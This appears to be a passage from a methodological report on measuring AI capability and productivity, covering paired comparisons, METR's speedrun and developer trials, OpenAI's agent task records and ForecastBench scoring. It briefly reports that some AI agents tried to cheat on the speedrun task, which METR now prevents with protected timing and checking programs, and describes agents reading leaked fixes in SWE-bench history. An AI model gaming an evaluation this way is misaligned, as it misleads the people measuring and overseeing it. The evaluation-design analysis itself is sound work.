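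The Pluribus data show how much knowing a program's strategy can improve precision. Pluribus's developers knew its strategy and used AIVAT to get a standard error of 25 mbb. Kim and Sandholm had the same hands without the strategy and could correct only for the cards. Their best main result, even with weighting, had a standard error of 75 mbb, so they would need about nine times as many hands to match the developers' precision.

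The limit is more severe outside games. Nobody knows the probability that a real customer will lose patience after a particular message, so an evaluator cannot tell how lucky an agent was when the customer stayed calm. With a simulated customer, the evaluator could draw several alternative customer replies at each turn, average their values, and subtract the value of the reply the agent received. All the replies come from the same distribution, so the correction would average zero under any value function fixed beforehand. It would not cancel the effect of the agent having annoyed the customer earlier, because every alternative reply would follow the same conversation.

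## The same starting state for everyone: METR's fixed research tasks

Starting every system from the same snapshot removes the need to measure difficulty only if the starting states are identical. An agent's environment includes much more than the files in its working folder.

### What a snapshot has to freeze

Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) uses examples from the company's own tests to show how small details can change what an agent does. The testers gave four models the same prompts on Linux and on Windows. Several used .NET, a Microsoft framework, on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux. Another test was meant to show which cloud provider an agent prefers when the prompt names none. The agent chose Microsoft's Azure, but its folder belonged to a user called "azureuser", so the testers could not tell whether the name had influenced the choice.

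Differences in software can also affect an agent's results. A project can include a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package it needs, so that every installation is the same. Developers' machines typically run a language server, a program that points out errors while the agent is still writing. A bare test machine may lack one, and the same agent then needs extra turns to find those errors later. Agent programs also update themselves, so two runs a few days apart can differ unintentionally. Microsoft recommends running tests in a container or virtual machine with known tool versions and publishing a record of the environment with every result, though a provider can still change a model on its own servers.

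Such differences do the most harm when they affect only one system, as when an evaluator tests one system before an update and the other after it. If both systems run in the same odd environment, the comparison is fair, but only for that environment. For example, models generally handle Linux commands better than Windows ones, and a model with an unusually large gap between the two would rank lower on Windows than on Linux.

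Hardware matters most when the score is a speed. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record was 86.10 seconds when one contributor tried to beat it, but the record-holding script took 86.74 seconds on the contributor's machine. The contributor's improved script took 86.22 seconds there, which was faster than the old script on the same machine but slower than the official record. The contest's maintainer therefore subtracted the 0.52-second difference between the two scripts on that machine from the old record and logged a new one of 85.58 seconds.

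A snapshot also has to specify what the agent is allowed to do. Some AI agents tried to cheat in early versions of the speedrun task (METR, 2026). METR now lets the agent edit only one file. Protected programs measure the time, check that the model starts out untrained, and calculate its accuracy.

### When the snapshot contains the answer

A snapshot of an old problem must also leave out everything people learned later. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI describe how the project code in each SWE-bench Verified task dates from before the fix. The projects use Git, a program that stores every saved change, or commit. Restoring an old version changes the files in the working folder but does not delete later commits. In 2025, researchers found that SWE-bench's copies still contained later commits, and an agent that listed a project's full history could read the fix in some of them.

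A comparison can still be unsound when every agent gets the same flawed copy. Suppose A and B can each fix half of the bugs unaided, but A looks through the full history on 20% of the tasks and finds the fix every time. A then scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and B scores 50%. The ten-point gap comes entirely from A looking at the history. If the evaluator used A as a reference policy, the tasks would also look easier than they are.

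Even with the later commits removed, an agent with internet access may find the fix online. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, warns that scores on old public projects can reflect both coding ability and the ability to find the known answer. It does not recommend blocking the internet or hiding the history in every test, since using both well is part of real programming. Evaluators should decide which ability they want to measure and set the agent's access to match.

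A snapshot can't remove what a model learned in training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested for this by giving models the bug report without any of the code and asking which file contained the bug. It reports accuracy of up to 76% on SWE-bench Verified for models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Bug reports sometimes contain clues, but such a high figure suggests that the models had learned about the projects in training. Two systems can therefore start from identical files and still face different problems, because one learned the solution in training.

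### What pairing removes

With a sound snapshot, the evaluator can run both systems on each task and take the difference between their results. This is a *paired comparison*. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two systems' success rates on a task and their runs are independent, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_A - R_B) = \mathrm{Var}(p_A - p_B) + E[p_A(1-p_A)] + E[p_B(1-p_B)].$$

The first term is zero if the gap between the systems is the same on every task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. The other two terms come from the randomness of single runs, and pairing does not reduce them.

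Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. A solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while B solves 80% and 20%. A is ten points better on both kinds. The standard error of the measured gap depends on the design:

| Design, with 100 tasks per system | One run per task | Four runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each system gets its own random tasks | 7.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Both systems get the same tasks | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

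Pairing with a single run per task helps only modestly here, because most of the noise comes from the runs. Repeating the runs helps much more once the tasks are the same, because differences between tasks no longer limit the precision. With enough runs the error would shrink toward zero, but only for those 100 tasks. To predict the gap on new tasks, the evaluator would still need to know how much the gap varies between tasks.

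### METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6

METR applied the idea to people working with AI in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. Participants all tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 (8/4.4).

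METR takes the performance level that the group using the older model, Opus 4.6, reached after eight hours and measures how soon the Fable 5 group reaches it. The script and this target level set the difficulty, and nothing Fable 5 does can change the target. Time was a poor measure of difficulty in the earlier examples because the agent's habits affected it, but here time is the outcome being measured.

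A group without any AI would be a more natural reference, but such groups have become hard to recruit. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part in a METR study because they did not want to work without AI. Using an older model as the reference avoids most of this problem, but the figure of 1.8 then describes only the gain from changing models, not the gain from using AI at all.

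The pilot gives everyone the same task, so a person tested under both conditions would remember how they had sped up the script the first time. The pilot therefore has to compare different people, and in a small trial, random assignment may still put better engineers in one group by chance. More participants would reduce that noise, but more hours of work per person would not remove it.

Converting performance into time can magnify this error. Improvements usually become harder to find as work goes on, so suppose each group's improvement is proportional to the square root of time. A speed-up of 1.8 then means Fable 5 users achieve only about 35% more improvement in the same time. If chance had made the reference level 10% higher, Fable 5 users would have needed 21% longer to reach it, and the speed-up would have been 1.5. If the level had been 10% lower, the speed-up would have been 2.2.

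The reference can also go out of date. If METR tests a new model on the same script next year, the participants may be better at working with AI than this year's were. Comparing their results with the stored Opus 4.6 results would then credit the new model with gains that came from the participants' experience. METR could avoid this by having some of the new participants use Opus 4.6.

### The expenditure horizon

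METR's speedrun study, published in July 2026, tested agents working alone. It introduced the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agents tested so far do better than people on small budgets but soon run out of ideas, so people achieve more on budgets above the horizon. This measure uses the size of the improvement, whereas METR's time horizon scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

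Six models started from record 78 of the speedrun, a script from March 2026 that completes training in 85.56 seconds. METR spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days. Each agent had 32 H100 chips for experiments, which accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

The agents' own scores overstated their progress. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the script, and measured training times vary from run to run. Even if all 650 were equally fast and the agent timed each one once, the shortest measured time would typically be about three standard deviations below the average. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

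METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 of labour per 1% speed-up. Opus 4.8 matched this rate up to $3,300 and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. For example, the maintainer would have rejected a change that froze part of the model just before it reached the target, because it was too closely fitted to that target.

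METR made only one such run per model. The reruns measure how fast each finished script is, but not whether the same model would find the same improvements if it started again. So the $1,000 gap between the two leading models could be due to chance.

### How uncertain the human cost is

The $2,500 figure comes from about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up at $150 an hour. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, and they recalled 142 hours of work for a total speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. The rate varied widely. One record took 5 hours for a 1.3% gain, and another took 16 hours for 0.3%.

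METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each contribution from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. For one small change, it estimated about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered spending 40, mostly on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code. (The developers who rated SWE-bench tasks after seeing the fix had a similar problem.) METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to match the interviews, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62. With that uncertainty alone, the estimate could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%.

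Both estimates leave out background thinking and discussion, which one contributor recalled taking about 500 hours over 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work in the interviews. The human figure also leaves out computing costs, which the agents' budgets include, but each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records together.

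METR recalculated the expenditure horizons with a lower and a higher human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 leads at the lowest assumed human cost. The horizons change far more than that assumption does. Cutting the human cost by a factor of 2.5 cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27. Opus 4.8's horizon of $14,400 is also above the $10,000 limit on each run, so it depends on the assumption that spending more would have brought no further gain. The speed-ups of 1.5% and 1% do not depend on the human cost, so they are a better basis for comparing the models.

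### Why record 78 is a hard place to start

The first speedrun script took about 45 minutes, so a 1% improvement saved 27 seconds. At record 78, a 1% improvement saves 0.86 seconds, not much more than the 0.64-second gap between one script's time and its official record in the earlier example. Later progress is therefore harder to detect as well as harder to make.

People also find later speed-ups harder. Up to about record 19, a 1% speed-up cost only about $200 of labour, because contributors could import techniques that other researchers had already published. Later contributors mostly had to invent something new. METR found that the cost per 1% then stayed fairly steady while training time fell by 57%.

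Agents have a further disadvantage at record 78 because earlier contributions to the script, including record 72, came from AI. If agents tend to find the same kinds of improvement, fewer of those are left for a new agent to find. The low horizons therefore reflect what an agent can add to this script, and they might have been higher on a script that only people had worked on.

An older starting point creates the opposite problem. METR first tried record 12, from November 2024, and found that models knew some of the later records. Opus 4.7 openly proposed to apply known speedrun improvements. METR left those runs out of its main results. Opus 4.8's training data extended to May 2026, after record 78 was set, but when METR asked, neither it nor any other model showed knowledge of records after 78.

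Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows how different the same kind of work can be with an easier starting point. The company, which builds AI infrastructure, ran 18 models 153 times on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, so hardware speed does not affect the score. The starting script needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, so a large improvement was known to be possible. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, a cut of 17%. The models had no internet access, but Prime Intellect found that all the successful techniques resembled methods in the literature.

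Fable 5 is also newer than any model in METR's study, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. But the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference from METR's results, because Opus 4.8 gained 1.5% from record 78 and cut the steps by 8% from Prime Intellect's starting script.

Models that begin from the same starting state can still have different budgets. Fable 5's best result is associated with 8.7 days of work, and Opus 5's, at 2,920 steps, with 2.9 days. After 24 hours the two models were much closer, at 3,010 and 3,045 steps. The table also lists only each model's best result, which favours models that had more attempts. An evaluator should give every model the same time, spending limit and number of runs, as well as the same files.

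### What one fixed task can say about others

A fixed task can show precisely that one model beats another on that task, but no number of runs on it can show how much the gap varies between tasks. Two models might differ by a factor of 1.8 in speeding up a script and hardly at all in deciding which experiment to run. The agents at OpenAI do very well at monitoring training runs but succeed on only 35% of the tasks that involve launching them.

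The requirements for a good fixed task also limit the kinds of research it can represent. METR looks for problems with a clear numerical score, steady progress and checks that take few resources, and acknowledges that these conditions could make agents look more useful than they are in research generally. The tasks leave out research in which someone must first work out what to optimise, because that work has no clear numerical score.

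Even if the 1.8-fold gain held for all coding, researchers would not become 1.8 times as productive, because they also do other work. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) gives a formula for the overall gain:

$$U = \big[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\big]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time spent on coding before the change, $g$ is the speed-up in coding, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other output. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $g = 1.8$, the overall gain is 1.29 if code cannot substitute for other output ($\sigma = 0$) and 1.4 if it substitutes fairly easily ($\sigma = 2$).

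Using several fixed tasks gives a better idea of how far a result generalises. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five, including a set of conceptual arguments and a version of the speedrun with a limited budget. Five tasks can show that a model's lead is confined to one kind of work, but they are too few to estimate its average lead across research as a whole.

A comparison from ordinary work gave a very different result from the pilot. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and its users went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated account of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that these developers got changes merged into their projects at nearly the same rate as before. This result is compatible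 with METR's pilot, which used an older reference model and measured how much faster a script ran. A count of merged changes treats a trivial fix the same as a major improvement. The developers also chose their own tasks, so they could have put off the hardest ones until Fable 5 came back.

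## Estimates made before work is assigned: METR's developer trial and OpenAI's task records

Many people can try to speed up the same script from the same files, but most software work happens only once, and a developer who has fixed a bug can't make a fair second attempt at it. An evaluator can still record the developer's estimate of how long each task will take before randomly deciding whether the developer may use AI.

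*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial of AI coding tools that METR ran in the first half of 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each issue, the developers first forecast how long it would take them with AI and how long without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on that issue. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

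Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Models have improved so much since then that the result is out of date, but the trial remains a good example of how to use difficulty estimates on work that nobody can repeat.

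Listing the issues before random assignment also fixed what the developers had to produce. Some earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

### How the forecasts entered the result

Becker and colleagues fitted this regression to the completion times:

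$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat T_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $T_i$ is the time issue $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat T_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The proportional effect of AI on time is $e^{\beta} - 1$, so a $\beta$ of about 0.174 gives the 19% slowdown.

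If every forecast is off by the same factor, only $\alpha$ changes. Similarly, an error that multiplies all of METR's task lengths by the same factor does not change the growth rate. The regression also estimates $\delta$, which scales the adjustment according to how closely actual times follow the forecasts. Poker evaluators scale a control variate in a similar way.

Random assignment gave the AI group slightly harder work. Its 136 issues had an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other 110 issues. A difference this size could easily arise by chance, but it makes AI look slower. Dividing the AI group's average time by the other group's, without adjusting for this difference, gives a slowdown of 34%.

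If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, correcting for the imbalance lowers the 34% to about 22%. The remaining gap between 22% and 19% probably comes from the logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long issues. Becker and colleagues got similar results with several other ways of estimating the effect.

They say that the forecasts substantially increased the trial's statistical power, and their correlations allow a rough estimate of how much. On issues without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. By the same formula as for control variates, the forecasts remove $0.59^2$, or about 35%, of the variance. The trial's 246 issues were then about as informative as 377 issues without forecasts. (The correlation is for times in minutes, while the regression uses logarithms, so the true figure may differ somewhat.)

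Without the forecasts, the same 19% estimate would have had an interval from about −2% to +44%, wide enough to include zero.

The forecasts left about two-thirds of the variance unexplained. A developer can discover halfway through that a small bug has a deep cause, which a forecast made at the start won't reflect. Developers also had some freedom about what to build after making their forecasts. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If they were doing more work on each issue, the 19% figure would overstate the slowdown. However, developers who said AI had expanded the scope of their work slowed down less than the others.

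The trial covered only part of the developers' work. METR asked them to split anything that would take more than two hours, so the issues were smaller than usual. Reviewing other people's code and discussing designs did not count as issues.

### Why the forecasts had to come before the draw

A forecast made after the draw would be an affected feature, because the developer would know whether AI was available. Suppose AI doesn't change how long work takes, but developers believe it saves a quarter of their time. For a two-hour issue, a developer would then forecast 90 minutes if AI is allowed and 120 minutes if it isn't. If AI is allowed, the regression would compare this issue with issues that take 90 minutes without AI. Since the issue still takes 120 minutes, AI would seem to make work 33% slower.

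The developers in METR's trial had a similar belief, expecting AI to cut their time by 24%. Adjusting for forecasts of this kind could have raised the estimated slowdown from 19% to about 57%.

Estimates made after the work would tend to cause the opposite error. A developer who spent three hours with AI on what should have been a two-hour issue might decide that it had always been a three-hour issue. Adjusting for that estimate would hide the hour that AI added. Asking how long the issue would have taken without AI would not fully solve the problem, because what happened would still influence the developer's answer.

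### The tasks that developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the newly recruited developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR regards these figures as only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

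The main problem arose before tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR lost developers who would not work without AI, and it found that 30% to 50% of those who took part were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

The comparison among submitted tasks is still unbiased, because developers chose the tasks before METR randomly assigned them to the two groups, so the groups were alike on average. A forecast made before a task was assigned would still be a sound difficulty anchor for that task. But the trial could no longer measure how much AI helped with the developers' work as a whole, because the tasks on which they expected AI to help most were missing.

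Suppose the held-back tasks made up a fifth of the new developers' work, measured in hours without AI, and that AI saved 4% of the time on the rest. If AI saves no time on the held-back tasks, its overall saving is about 3%. If it saves 90% on them, as the developer expected in the 20-hour example, the overall saving is about 21%. The trial would produce the same data in both cases, so we can't determine which is true by adjusting the data from the submitted tasks.

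Adjusting for forecast time does not help, because a held-back task and a submitted one can both take 20 hours without AI even if AI speeds up only one of them. An evaluator could try giving more weight to submitted tasks on which AI was forecast to save a lot of time. This would work only if some such tasks remained in the trial and the evaluator knew how common they are in the developers' normal work.

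*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, uses the data METR collected to estimate the effect of this selection. Its estimate is a speedup of about 20%, which is deliberately on the high side and not meant as a best guess. The estimate shows how large the effect could plausibly be, but not how fast AI would have been on tasks that nobody submitted.

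The first trial suggests that the tasks developers hold back are ones where AI would help more, so leaving them out biases the estimate. Although developers were wrong about AI's average effect, they could tell roughly where it would help more. The slowdown was smaller on issues where they forecast larger time savings, and it disappeared on those with the largest forecasts. METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the true speedup.

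Some developers in the second trial also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem for the comparison. If developers abandon their hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the finished tasks in that group are easier, and AI looks worse than it is. Forecasts can help here because they would show that the tasks finished without AI were expected to be shorter. They would not correct for difficulties that developers discovered only after starting.

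This problem was much smaller in the first trial. Developers accidentally left only 13 issues unfinished, 7 without AI and 6 with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because an issue proved too hard, but said the ban on AI was not the reason. Among developers who left no issues unfinished by accident, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result.

### METR's options for a new design

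METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour for the second trial, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. METR believes the main cause was developers' growing expectations of AI, but it is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Developers who have agreed to a few well-paid days of work may be more willing to accept random assignment, even when it requires them to work without AI.

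METR could instead assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason to refuse to take part. The result would also be less precise, because with 57 developers METR would be comparing two groups of fewer than 30 people each.

METR also listed fixed tasks as an option and later tried them in its November pilot. Questionnaires and records of ordinary work would cover a wider range of work, but neither would use random assignment to make the groups comparable.

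An easier addition would be to have developers log the tasks they hold back, with the same two forecasts they make for the others. The log would show how much work was missing and how much the developers expected AI to speed it up, though not how long those tasks take without AI.

Even with a complete set of tasks, a newer problem with measuring time would remain. Developers who run AI agents often work on something else while they wait, and some told METR that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. These errors mainly affect tasks done with AI, and no measure of task difficulty can correct them.

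### Who estimates the hours at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often agents succeed at tasks that its own researchers give them. In November 2026, it reported that success had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. Such records cover more real work than any trial could, but the tasks are not randomly assigned, and OpenAI estimates their difficulty without timing a person on each one.

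In its September report, OpenAI used what it called an agentic classifier to study whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by estimated human time. An AI model appears to have made those estimates. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, published in June 2026, gives more detail about a related measure for users of Codex, its coding agent. A language model with access to the session transcript estimated how long each task would take a person. OpenAI describes those estimates as "directional rather than exact."

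A judge with access to the transcript can see both the user's request and the agent's actions. But the June study covered ordinary Codex users, and Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method for research tasks between September and November. The November estimates may therefore not draw on finished sessions, as the June ones did.

If the judge sees the agent's attempt, the agent can affect its own difficulty label. Suppose an agent struggles for a long time and fails at a task that a person could do in an hour. The judge might put the task in the two-to-four-hour band because the attempt was long, and the failure would lower that band's success rate. A better model might need only a few steps to solve a task that would take a person three hours. The judge might then label it a one-hour task, which would remove a success from the two-to-four-hour band. How much these errors distort the trend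 depends on how they change from one model to the next.

OpenAI could fix this by showing the judge only what existed when the researcher made the request. The judge would need the earlier conversation and the project's files, since a request such as "try the other fix" may be unclear without them. OpenAI would also have to use the same judge for every month. If a newer model judged the October tasks, it could put them in different bands just because it estimates human completion times differently.

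OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes from its September figures. If 100 sessions include 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain cases, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A rise in the reported rate could therefore partly reflect a change in which outcomes the classifier can verify.

Joining the September and November reports into one trend would also mix two different measures of success. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count tasks completed without any, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

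### When researchers learn what to delegate

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. People who use an agent every day learn what it does well and can raise its success rate by giving it more of that work, even if every time estimate is correct.

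Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, all of which would take a person three hours. In March, researchers don't yet know this and delegate mostly coding. By October, they have learned to give the model more monitoring:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tasks delegated | 10 | 50 |
| Monitoring tasks completed | 7 | 35 |
| Coding tasks delegated | 90 | 50 |
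| Coding tasks completed | 18 | 10 |
| Success rate in the two-to-four-hour band | 25% | 45% |

The success rate rises by 20 points, although the model has not changed and is no better at either kind of task.

Some of this probably happened at OpenAI. Its September report describes notable growth in the use of agents to monitor training runs, the work with the 79% success rate. But researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which may be harder for agents even within the same time band. That shift would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

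The differences in success rate between broad kinds of work also seem too small to explain the whole 23-point rise. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Moving a fifth of all tasks from infrastructure to communication would raise the average by about 5 points, and researchers would have had to move nearly nine-tenths of their tasks to raise it by 23. This calculation doesn't set a firm limit on how much a change in tasks could explain, because success rates differ more between narrower kinds of work, and researchers may also learn which requests within each kind are likely to succeed.

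OpenAI could remove part of the effect by calculating the success rate for each kind of work and then weighting those rates by March's mix of work in every month. In the example, that gives 25% in both March and October. This adjustment would not correct for choices within a category. If researchers learn to keep the most complicated coding problems for themselves, the remaining coding tasks become easier while their label and estimated length stay the same.

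This selection also makes it harder to use the figures, as Naam does, to measure what AI can do in real work. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google, and that forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too high. Part of that gap arises because someone who knows a field may need far less time than METR's baseliners, as Naam acknowledges. The 16-minute figure also covers only tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, which are not a random sample of research work. Naam's finding that this horizon grew slowly from June to October is even harder to interpret, because its growth would have slowed if researchers had started trusting the agents with harder tasks.

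Running an older model on current requests would separate the model's progress from the change in tasks. If the March model succeeded at 38% of October's two-to-four-hour tasks, 15 points of the rise from 23% to 46% would come from the change in tasks and 8 from the better model. OpenAI can't replay every session, since a training run that needed monitoring in October has already finished, but it could send a small random share of new requests to the older model. Researchers should not know which requests those are until the work is done, or they might hold back the tasks they least want the older model to handle.

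## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions: ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI models for the probabilities of future events and compares them with *superforecasters*, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. Once an event such as an election is over, nobody can make a genuine forecast of its outcome, so new forecasters cannot easily attempt old questions. This makes it hard to compare them with earlier forecasters.

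*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gave people and models the same 200 questions, and the superforecasters' median forecast clearly beat the best model. But the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, while models get new questions every two weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common.

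### The Brier score and the Brier Index

Let $f$ be the probability that a forecaster gives an event, and let the outcome $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is $(f-o)^2$, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the *Brier Index*:

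$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{average Brier score}}\right).$$

Perfect forecasts get an index of 100, and always answering 50% gets 50. A Brier score of 0.09 gives an index of 70, which is what a forecaster would get by giving 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't. An index of 70 does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

Unlike the Brier score, the index can reward overstated confidence. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would maximise the expected index by answering 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this flaw when a reader raised it. The rankings are unaffected because the index ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

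Neither measure allows for how predictable the events were. If an event's true probability is $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$E[(f-o)^2] = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Even a perfect forecaster, whose forecast $f$ always equals the true probability $p$, has an average Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses but less than 0.05 on events with a 95% chance of happening. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in forecasting performance.

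### The market as a reference forecaster

Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. These questions already have a market price or crowd forecast, $m$, and ForecastBench's main leaderboard defines a question's difficulty as the squared error of that forecast on the day the entries were due:

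$$d = (m-o)^2.$$

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the question's difficulty $d$, plus the average difficulty $\bar d$ of all the questions. Adding $\bar d$ puts the result back on the usual Brier scale.

Suppose forecaster A averages 0.10 on questions where the market averages 0.15, and forecaster B averages 0.08 on questions where the market averages 0.09. With $\bar d = 0.12$, the adjustment reverses their order:

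| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Brier Index before adjustment | 68.4 | 71.7 |
| Brier Index after adjustment | 73.5 | 66.8 |

The market is a reference policy whose answer to each question stays fixed and doesn't depend on the evaluated models' scores. Dominus (2026) checked this in *The Copier Line* against the benchmark's published code and data. Over five days in August, none of the 2,987 market difficulties on the main leaderboard changed. Nobody can calculate $d$ until the outcome is known, but the outcome is the same for every forecaster.

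Subtracting the market's score also removes much of the luck. The expected difference is $(f-p)^2 - (m-p)^2$, so the unavoidable $p(1-p)$ term cancels. The market's own error, $(m-p)^2$, remains and varies between questions. Where the market is almost exactly right, even a perfect forecaster can hardly beat it. About half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to beat the market.

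Harder questions therefore give forecasters more opportunity to gain on the market. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by 1 unit between questions, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67. If the same held for whole sets of questions, moving from B's set to A's would raise the market's score by 0.06 and an average forecaster's by 0.04. The adjusted score would improve by 0.02, half of A's lead in the example, with no change in skill. The bias seems to be smaller for strong forecasters, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changes their result.

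Forecasters can also see this reference, or an older version of it. ForecastBench includes the price from ten days before the due date in the prompts for its main leaderboard, and the superforecasters had it too. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions and that its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994.

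Copying the market price from the prompt doesn't alter the difficulty measure, but it means a model can score well without forecasting skill of its own. In August, submitting that price unchanged would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically got 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests.

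### Dataset questions have no price

The other half of the questions come from templates filled in with public data. One question was whether the number of riots in the Philippines would exceed its average over the past year. No prediction market covers these questions, so ForecastBench has to estimate their difficulty from the forecasters' results.

The simplest way is to subtract the average score of everyone who answered the question, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does in a separate evaluation of forecasting systems. But that average, like a raw success rate, depends on who attempted the question. ForecastBench instead fits a *two-way fixed effects* model to the Brier scores:

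$$b_{iq} = a_i + d_q + \text{error}.$$

Each forecaster $i$ has a number $a_i$ that measures how badly it generally does, and each question $q$ has a difficulty $d_q$. A joint fit sets all these numbers to minimize the squared errors. Item response theory works in much the same way, and *An IRT forecasting model* extends it to probability forecasts.

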